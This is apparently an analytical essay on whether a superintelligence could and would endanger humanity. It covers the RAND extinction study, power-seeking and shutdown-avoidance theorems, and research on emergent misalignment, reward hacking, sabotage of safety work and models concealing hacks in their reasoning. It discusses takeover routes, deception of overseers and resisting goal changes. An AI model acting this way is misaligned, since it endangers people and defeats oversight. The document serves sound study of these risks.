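AI's scientific record is strongest on work that can be done entirely on a computer. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, required no experiments or physical materials. The proof is good evidence that AI can out-think experts on hard abstract problems, but weak evidence that it could develop a new weapon or run a factory.

How much would faster thinking speed up physical research? Suppose a project spends a share $s$ of its time waiting for the physical world and the rest thinking. If an AI thinks $k$ times faster than people do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

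$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles the project's speed. If a tenth is spent waiting, the project runs about ten times faster, and if a hundredth is, about 90 times. After a point, extra intelligence does almost nothing to speed up the project unless it also reduces the waiting.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would. According to Kraus, they expect a superintelligence working on biochemistry to rely on simulations and to get far more out of existing data. They also expect it to design its technology with enough slack to work despite gaps in its knowledge, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. All of these would make $s$ smaller. Kraus agrees that the gains could be very large, but doubts that inventions on the scale of the book's microscopic self-replicating factories would come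 easily, especially to an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the delay is the self-driving car. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads kill people and companies could only expand their tests gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in drug testing and economic policy, where they think society won't and shouldn't allow a rapid increase in experiments.

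This is a good reason to expect law-abiding companies to move slowly, but it applies only partly to a hostile superintelligence. Much of the delay came from caution, and an AI that didn't care who got hurt would have no reason to be cautious, except to avoid being noticed. It would still have to wait for physical processes, such as a building going up or a material wearing out.

### AI as a normal technology

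Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people get it mainly from technology. Humans today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. If intelligence alone produced power, those ancestors should have been able to do so too.

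Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared sequence into two steps. AI first gains power by becoming more capable, and that power then leads to a loss of control. Most people who fear superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent a capable AI from becoming powerful, and they think the world already makes this fairly easy because organisations take a long time to change. Factories gained little from electric motors until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old by AI standards, but they show that many people can try a tool without depending on it.

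A widely sold program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. But hospitals bought the program before anyone found the fault, so people who adopt AI slowly do not necessarily adopt it carefully.

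Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that redesigns itself overnight still can't make a regulator approve a drug any sooner. They also say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because it predicts slow effects on society even if AI's abilities grow fast. By that standard, the Riemann proof does not count against their view. But progress in AI's abilities can then hardly ever refute it, and people would have to wait for the effects on society to find out if it was wrong.

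Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a limit on how good strategy can get. A lot of what happens in elections and wars is random, and they think trained teams with fairly simple tools can already forecast such events almost as well as anyone ever could. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they count tools as part of human ability and never meant unaided brains. If they are right about forecasting, a superintelligence would often be surprised too, and a long secret plan with many steps would be risky for it.

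They also conclude from the point about tools that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with AI. That sounds right as long as the AI is on those people's side. If the best AI were the opponent, people would have to fight it with weaker AIs, or with copies of it, which they would have no good reason to trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, because much of it is secret and it works by different rules. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but armed forces are an obvious place to look when asking whether an AI could take power. They describe the outcome they consider most typical, give no probabilities, and decline to predict what comes after it. A person could accept everything they say about the next few decades and still believe that there is a 10% chance of something much worse, or that the danger comes later.

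*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the step from "the effects arrive gradually" to "this is like earlier technologies". A person can accept every fact about electric motors and still reject that step, because no motor ever had aims of its own. Slow adoption may not be much of an obstacle to a patient AI. If companies and governments take 40 years to hand over their important work, AI will still end up doing it, and people may by then find AI as hard to do without as electricity is now. Slow adoption does provide time to notice problems, which could be very valuable.

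### Whether AI could kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked on preventing nuclear war, examined the other ability in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, since someone more imaginative might still do so.

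They looked at three threats and reached a different conclusion about each. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. Such a war would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive and might rebuild.

The team could not tell whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To kill everyone, an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves as soon as they understood what was happening.

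The RAND team worried most about malicious geoengineering, a deliberate effort to make the planet too hot to live on. Ordinary climate change would not do this, even if AI sped it up. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that the deliberate version is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it. Vermeer's remark that killing everyone would be very hard may therefore make the study sound more reassuring than it is. The team members were sceptics trying to defend a sceptical hypothesis, but they found one threat that may refute it and another that they couldn't rule out.

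Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. A superintelligence would probably be good at persuading and hiding, so its main practical obstacles would be gaining physical control and becoming independent of people.

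The claim that an AI would have to aim to kill everyone is more doubtful. It follows from the threats the team chose, none of which could plausibly wipe out humanity by accident. But people have driven many species to extinction just by clearing their habitats. An AI that controlled the world's industry and kept expanding it for some purpose of its own might make the planet unlivable without aiming to kill anyone.

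There are two more reasons to treat the verdicts as a lower limit on the danger. The team mostly examined the threats one at a time, although they say that a capable attacker might combine them and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. They also examined only known technologies. Someone listing ways to destroy a city in 1825 would not have thought of the atomic bomb. But more than 100,000 people worked on building the first atomic bombs, so building a new kind of weapon may still take an enormous workforce.

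### An AI in power would not have to hurry

Critics of the RAND study replied that it tested the wrong plan. In its scenarios, an AI tries to kill people who are still running the world, but conquerors rarely work like that. They show enough strength that the other side gives up. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The critics argue that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, because nobody could interrupt it.

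This reply can change the estimate dramatically. Let $p$ be the chance that a superintelligence could take power, $q$ the chance that it could kill everyone after doing so, and $r$ the chance that it could kill everyone without taking power first. Then

$$P(\text{could}) = pq + (1-p)\,r.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that killing everyone without taking power is nearly impossible, so $r$ is 2%. If $p$ is 50% and $q$ is 95%, the total is about 48%. The RAND team mostly studied $r$, and with these numbers, anyone who took their result as an estimate of the total would be far too optimistic. If $p$ were only 5%, the total would be under 7%. The critics are right that control would make extinction much easier, but they also have to show that an AI could get control, and they rely largely on historical comparisons to do so. Germany already had an army inside the Netherlands when Rotterdam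 burned, whereas a superintelligence would have to acquire something that frightened people as much, or get them to give up power without noticing.

### How long AI will need people

At present AI could not survive without people, who mine the metals, make the chips, repair the power lines and replace failed parts in data centres. The RAND team thought that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that wanted to keep running and understood its situation would have a strong reason not to kill everyone yet.

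This dependence protects people from a sudden massacre much better than from a takeover, since rulers can depend on the people they rule, as kings have always depended on farmers. It also lasts only until machines can do the work. The RAND team thought that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Companies already want such robots for ordinary commercial reasons, so an AI would not have to arrange for them to be built. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into jobs that machines can't do yet, including specifying and supervising what AI does, roughly as happened with earlier machines. But supervising an AI gives people power only if the AI obeys them, and an AI that had taken over would not have to.

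To do without people, machines would have to maintain the power stations, the mines and the chip factories, and also build the machines that maintain them. If they could do only 99% of this, everything would still stop once the spare parts ran out. Until machines could do all of it, people could in principle shut an AI down by refusing to work for it. But they would have to know they were working for it, and enough of them would have to refuse at once. A technician paid to replace broken drives in a data centre might never find out that the company was taking orders from an AI.

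## Why an AI's goals might conflict with human survival

Whether a superintelligence would act in ways that threaten human survival depends on its goals. Most arguments about those goals go back to two theses that Nick Bostrom set out in 2012 and used again in *Superintelligence*.

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants as an end in itself. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) gives the examples of a brilliant AI that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

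According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have the same intermediate aims. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and gaining resources. Whether an AI's goal is to make paperclips or to dance, it can't pursue that goal once it has been switched off, and more resources would help it. Stephen Omohundro had reached similar conclusions in 2008.

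According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If this is true, we can't assume that a highly intelligent AI will share our values, but we still don't know which goals it will have. Even without knowing its goals, we could predict some of its behaviour if the instrumental convergence thesis is true, because AIs with very different goals would then tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

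### How harm follows without hostility

Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It might come to kill people as follows:

1. There is always another digit to calculate, so the AI never has enough.
2. More computers would produce more digits. Computers take metal, land and electricity, so the AI sets out to get them.
3. People could switch the AI off or take its computers away, which would mean fewer digits. So it has a reason to make sure they can't.
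4. People need some of the same land and energy, and a planet cool enough to live on. The AI's expansion takes these away, or the AI removes people because they are in the way.

At no point does the AI dislike anyone. In Yudkowsky's words, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Even a sensible goal could conflict with human survival. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The superintelligence gives every person several tumours because this is the fastest way to test millions of untried drugs.

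But the argument works only if the AI's goal is open-ended or very demanding. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would not help it, because either would delay the milk.

Even if power would be useful to an AI, the AI would pursue it only if none of its other goals held it back. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught. To argue that a catastrophe would follow, one has to show that the AI would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because they don't find the prospect appealing.

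### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses mathematics that assumes nothing about human psychology to answer critics who have long suspected that fears of power-hungry AI project human ambitions onto machines.

A small case contains the main idea. An agent has two buttons. One shuts it down forever, and the other opens a corridor to three rooms, where it can pick any room and stay for good. That makes four possible end states. Each gets a reward at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution, and the agent cares only about its reward in the long run. It therefore heads for whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so

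$$P(\text{avoiding shutdown is best}) = \frac{3}{4}.$$

Suppose an agent can choose between $n$ rooms and shutdown, and each option is equally likely to be its favorite. The probability that it chooses a room is $n/(n+1)$. With three rooms, the agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of its four options, even though the agent has no fear of death and shutdown is on average no worse than any particular room.

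The theorem is about rearrangements of rewards rather than rewards drawn at random. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to three quarters for a toy environment. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive has a great many options, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

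Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as roughly how well it could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3. An agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power in this sense, even if it doesn't try to conquer anyone.

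The shutdown result relies on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent behaves in the best possible way for its reward function, not just in a good way that it has learned.
- It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so short-term costs don't matter.
- Shutdown is a state it can never leave, and there are other states in which it could remain.
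- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents usually see only part of their environment and that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to apply in these cases too. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland adds 97 end states to the three rooms. By the same reasoning as before, 97% of random agents would choose to go there and stay. If the theorem predicted how real AIs behave, we could make them safe by building a big enough Dreamland. Hardly anyone would expect this to work, because a clever AI would presumably regard the Dreamland states as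 much the same. If so, the number of states in the diagram isn't good evidence about whether an AI would avoid shutdown either.

The objection makes it hard to treat the three-quarters figure as a forecast. It weakens the informal argument less, because no matter how the diagram is drawn, an AI that wants more digits of pi won't get them from shutdown or Dreamland.

### Whether most goals favour power

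Gallow examines a wider range of decisions, and assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random. That is, we expect it to like every possible world equally, it is as likely to like a given world more than average as less, and we can't infer how much it likes one world from how much it likes another. Gallow then proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. It would be as likely to prefer seizing a power station to baking a cake as the reverse, because every set of desires is as likely as the opposite set, in which the AI loves whatever it hated in the first.

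This is compatible with the three-quarters figure above, because in that example the agent compares shutdown with the best of three rooms rather than with one particular room. Gallow finds the same effect. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for ten days, and each day can either take that day's prize and stop or wait for the next. If its tastes are random, it has a 10% chance of liking the first prize best, and so a 90% chance of waiting. Agents with random tastes therefore lean towards keeping their choices open. Gallow also finds that they lean towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping their present desires.

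Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, which make up most of Bostrom's list. An act that leaves an agent more choices need not keep it alive. If an agent could either take a safe option that ended the game or play Russian roulette and choose again each time it survived, more of its possible plans would begin with playing. Killing everyone might leave an AI with fewer choices, because thinking beings constantly force decisions on one another. An act can also be more likely than any alternative and still be unlikely. A person picking a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither.

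Gallow's model assumes that an AI's desires are independent of one another, which is a serious weakness. In the model, an AI that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other to love one with 1,001. Few things we would call goals work like that. An AI that wants more paperclips would find money and electricity very useful. Gallow does show that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from ignorance of an AI's desires, but this is weak evidence about how an AI with an ordinary goal would behave.

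Whether an AI tries to keep its present goals matters because people who notice that it has the wrong goals will want to change them. Suppose an AI can either keep its desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or let someone change its desires so that it will certainly choose $a$. If the values of these three outcomes are random and independent, there is a two-thirds chance that the best one requires the AI to keep its desires.

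*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This may well be right about rationality, but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI deciding whether to let people change its goal still has the old one and would probably base its decision on it.

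Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, or more exactly, by the set of probability distributions over outcomes available to it. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and more, and is virtually certain to choose it if it widens the range in every direction. With a little idealisation, survival counts as such an option, because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing.

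Most real choices involve gaining some possibilities and losing others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can predict every such choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a 1/3 chance each. Another lets it raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose the first option, which guarantees success, because the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict which one an agent will choose unless we know more about its likely goals.

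But near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is more useful than almost anything else for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of getting such power than of agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and uses up resources. If so, a superintelligence's abilities affect the "would" factor as well as the "could" factor. An AI that behaved well when it had no chance of taking over might behave differently once it had one, even if its goals never changed.

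Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends is so easy-going that any of them could choose the pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the toppings. But one agent's power does come at another's expense when they want incompatible things and won't defer to each other, which is how most people imagine humans and a misaligned superintelligence.

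### From possible goals to trained goals

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Tarsney says explicitly that the paper gives no reason to think real AIs will have anything like random goals. Gallow mentions but sets aside the natural thought that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary.

Thorstad makes this point most forcefully. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make you a robber. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would make you a criminal of some kind. But your upbringing didn't assign your values at random, so your decency isn't a matter of luck. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would be in much the same position if it had an imperfect but real capacity for moral learning and were trained on imperfect but reasonable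 data.

The example of the old lady is a good reply to anyone who treats a count of possible goals as a probability. It is a weaker reason for confidence about AI, because training would have to shape an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. Developers can reward only the behaviour they see in situations they can set up, and many goals may lead to the same behaviour in those situations but different behaviour elsewhere. Thorstad describes a simple game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks systems with broader training are much less likely to make such mistakes.

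In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument from possible goals to trained ones. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), they considered only goals that fit an agent's training, and argued formally that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is more relevant than an argument about all possible goals, but it still depends on how likely training is to produce each of the goals that fit, and training might strongly favour the harmless ones. *The Veto Variable* also cites a warning from Turner, the lead author of the original theorem, that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximise the reward they were trained on.

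How an AI is trained could greatly affect the risk. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. A commenter replied that nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so we can't infer that nobody would want to. This is a good objection to the claim about seizing control, but it matters less for extinction, because most tyrants want people to rule over.

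Cohen and Hutter still think an AI poses an existential risk if it plans over long periods and its training rewards competence rather than resemblance to humans. Today's models learn first from human writing and then from rewards for succeeding at tasks, so the reassuring argument covers only the first part of their training.

Non-random goals could also be worse than random ones in some ways. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI companies want to sell AI workers, and a good worker promotes its employer's success. Employers compete, often over things that only one of them can have, so developers will deliberately build AIs that take some people's side against others. Human employees do this without killing anyone, but they also have values of their own and can't overpower everybody else.

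### Whether a smarter AI would have better morals

Many people doubt that a mind far wiser than ours would destroy humanity to make paperclips, because they think anything clever enough to redesign the world would also work out that killing people is wrong. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis is false for superintelligence.

The usual answer is that a mind can know what is right without caring about it. A skilled con artist may understand how much the victim will suffer, and may even use that understanding to make the con work. To defend the objection, someone would have to show that any mind that fully understood a moral truth would act on it. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries without settling it.

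Even a superintelligence that discovered the true morality and followed it might not protect us. Thorstad mentions the view that humanity's replacements could be wiser and more numerous than we are, so a future without humans might not be a catastrophe. An AI that found this convincing could sincerely want to do good and still want humanity replaced. So the objection works only if the true morality favours our survival and the AI both finds it and acts on it.

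Thorstad's own argument is more modest and doesn't depend on moral truths. It is that language models come to understand what people value by learning from vast amounts of human writing. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and end suffering.

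This reply is a good answer to stories in which an AI takes an instruction too literally, since a superintelligence would surely know that nobody wanted the tumours. But an AI that understood our values perfectly and didn't share them would have every reason to give the same reply, so we couldn't tell from the reply which kind of AI we had. AIs that learn to understand human values may still usually come to share them. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones training tends to produce.

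### An AI with no reason to destroy people

Cappelen and colleagues point out that humanity could survive even if an AI lacked good morals, as long as it had no reason to destroy people. It might care only about obscure mathematics, for instance, or leave Earth to explore space. They call this "AI indifference", and the AI they have in mind has nothing to gain by harming people. The AI that calculates pi is dangerous because it is indifferent to people and its goal gives it something to gain by harming them.

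They doubt that many AIs would stay in that position. Every AI runs on computers that use a lot of energy and materials, so an AI that wanted to prove more and more theorems could compete with people for them, as the pi calculator might. How far it went would depend partly on how much the AI would have to give up to spare people. Even an AI that had no other conflict with people might resist their attempts to control it.

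Commercial incentives also create a risk, because a company may keep building superintelligences until it gets a useful one. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that immediately leaves Earth without hurting anyone or taking much with it. The company has lost an expensive product and learned nothing that would frighten it, so it tries to build one that stays and does what customers want. If each new design independently had a 95% chance of being harmless, the chance that ten in a row were harmless would be only about 60%.

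This pressure works against AIs that ignore people without favouring AIs that kill them. Customers want to stay alive, so companies have good reason to choose AIs that at least seem to care about keeping them alive. The danger comes from having to keep building powerful agents that are deeply involved in human affairs, any of which might have the wrong goals.

The philosopher Rory Svarc objected that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. Countries often have incompatible goals but rarely destroy each other, and a state that seeks power may still care somewhat about people elsewhere. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point, but argue that peace between countries relies partly on deterrence, and people might have no way to hurt a superintelligence. That is a fair reply about deterrence, but it doesn't answer Svarc's point about caring.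 A state may leave a weaker neighbour alone because its own citizens would be horrified to see it destroyed, even if destroying it would be easy. An AI that cared about people even a little might also leave them alone.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that the strength of convergence could depend on how people treat AIs. If people constantly delete AIs and replace them with better ones, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals, self-preservation and power would be more valuable to those AIs, and their desire for both would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

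They don't claim that any of this proves alignment will fail. For their purposes, it is enough if instrumental convergence lowers the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points. MIRI makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. None of the theorems could establish that without evidence about the goals that training produces.

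## Whether training produces AI that would protect people

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model guesses the next word throughout a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its guesses. To predict what people write, the model has to learn a lot about how they think. By the end it can continue a kind doctor's letter or a con artist's sales pitch equally well, so pretraining alone doesn't determine what sort of character a user will meet.

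Developers then narrow this down to the polite assistant. They show the model examples of good answers, and people or other AIs compare pairs of its answers so that the algorithm can make the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model attempts huge numbers of tasks, such as repairing a program, and a grader scores each attempt. Whatever the model did in its successful attempts becomes more likely next time.

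Nobody writes a goal into the model at any stage. Roughly, reinforcement learning pushes up the average reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[R(x, a)],$$

where $x$ is a situation from the training set $D$, $a$ is what the model does in it, and $R$ is the grader's score. Two models with different goals that act identically in every situation in $D$ earn the same score, so the score can't favour either of them. Something else might, such as which goal is easier to learn from where pretraining left off, but nobody can yet predict this reliably.

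Suppose a company trains an AI accountant that always reports errors in the books. It might do this because it cares about honest accounts, because it likes approval, or because it wants a high score and has learned that graders look for unreported errors. It would behave the same way in each case while somebody checked the books. Once the checks stopped, only an AI that cared about honest accounts would still have a reason to report errors.

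Tests can separate these motives, but only if the AI doesn't recognise them as tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking, and that such a model misbehaves in any test it fails to spot. If such a model would spot half of all tests, passing ten tests cuts the chance from 10% to about 0.01%. If it would spot 95%, passing ten cuts the chance only to about 6%. If it would spot every test, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

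Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models focus on the score itself. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly favoured hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions as training went on. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained agents that could see their own payoff, such as a balance or a score on a dashboard. The agents then pursued the displayed number at the expense of the real task in areas where they had never trained.

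### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training doesn't reliably instil the goal developers intend, and they rely heavily on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever made our ancestors leave more surviving descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex and company rather than as many descendants as possible. Those wants led to descendants in the world where they evolved. Once people were clever enough to change that world, they invented contraception, and sweeteners that taste of sugar but contain almost no energy. Hardly any men donate regularly to sperm banks, although doing so would spread their genes widely.

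Someone who had studied early humans would have struggled to predict any of this, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same trouble with AI. In one example, an AI learns to paint a barn red. It may have acquired a liking for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and its makers can't tell which, because any of these would lead it to paint the barn. A superintelligence could satisfy such likings without barns or people, and by the argument from instrumental convergence, it might also want people out of the way.

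The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, accepts that you don't always get what you train for, but thinks the analogy with evolution leaves out too much. Evolution had no foresight, and could not test how Stone Age people would respond to contraceptive pills and then adjust them. Developers can run a model through thousands of invented situations, including ones designed to tempt it, then correct what went wrong and test again. They can also look inside the model, though so far not very well.

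Dog breeding is arguably a closer comparison, because breeders select for temperament on purpose, and most dogs are gentle with children. But no breeder has had to worry about how a dog would behave if it were smarter than its owners. Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply to MacAskill is similar. The most important situation is one in which the AI really could take over and knows it. Developers can't stage that situation convincingly, and they have to do all their testing and retraining before it arises.

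Evolution shows that a capable mind can end up with goals that its training never rewarded for their own sake. But it is a single case, and evolution had no intended result, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens when a trainer is deliberately guiding the process.

### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

MacAskill also objects that the book doesn't distinguish misalignment from catastrophic misalignment. A chatbot that flatters its users has a flaw its makers didn't intend, but nobody expects that flaw to cause human extinction. For a flaw to lead to extinction, the AI must also have a goal that people's survival gets in the way of, be motivated enough to fight for it, and have nothing else in its character that holds it back.

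An AI could have quite strange goals and still prefer to live with people. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning all the world's resources if it tries to take over and gets nothing if it fails, while people would give it 1% if it cooperated. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, taking over has the higher expected value, 0.4 against 0.01. But if the first 1% already gives it 90% of everything it could want, cooperating is better, at 0.9 against 0.4. So it matters a great deal whether training produces AIs that are easily satisfied. However, taking over becomes more attractive as the AI gets stronger. With a 95% chance of winning, even the easily satisfied AI would do slightly better by taking over, unless it also cared about the people it would harm.

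Yudkowsky and Soares think small errors in an AI's values grow into large ones. An AI that likes getting approving looks would treat people well as long as they were the only source. If it could make something that satisfied the same liking better, it would no longer need people. Whether it would then harm them depends on whether it has also learned restraints, such as a refusal to kill, and whether these survive as it becomes more capable. Developers do train restraints into their models. MacAskill therefore considers a takeover worryingly likely but far from certain, and puts the probability at roughly 1% to 40%.

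### How narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training can affect much more of a model's behaviour than its trainers intended. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. They also trained a comparison model on the same insecure code, but in its examples the users said they wanted the code for a security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the misalignment came from what the code implied about the person writing it.

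The experimenters had chosen the bad examples, but models also pick up bad habits on their own. One is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a program appear to pass its tests without working. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn reward hacking on the kind of coding tasks the company uses for training. The model began to misbehave in other ways too. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

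They also found that adding one line to the training instructions, saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting, removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still hacked. Their explanation is that the model had learned in pretraining that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, so learning to cheat shifted it towards a worse character overall. Telling it that hacking was acceptable weakened that association. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) responds that if the fix comes down to choosing the right prompt, "we have no fix". That seems too harsh, since the remedy follows from a theory that also explains the security class result, but it works only on cheating that developers expect.

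Other researchers repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently learned to hack, and then showed egregious misalignment in some tests but little in others. When the researchers added a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem.

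### Training a model to hide its reasoning

Today's models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to catch bad intentions early. Google's safety report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes how easily training can spoil this. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking fell by 61% over the run, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track real hacking, the number of hacks it never mentioned roughly quadrupled.

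This was one small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the reasoning had no effect on the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning was probably the cause. Partly for this reason, Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The released Argon did better in tests, taking none of the chances they gave it to sabotage its own monitoring, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

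Even careful developers can test only for what they have thought of. Cheng notes that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Cheating that passes between agents

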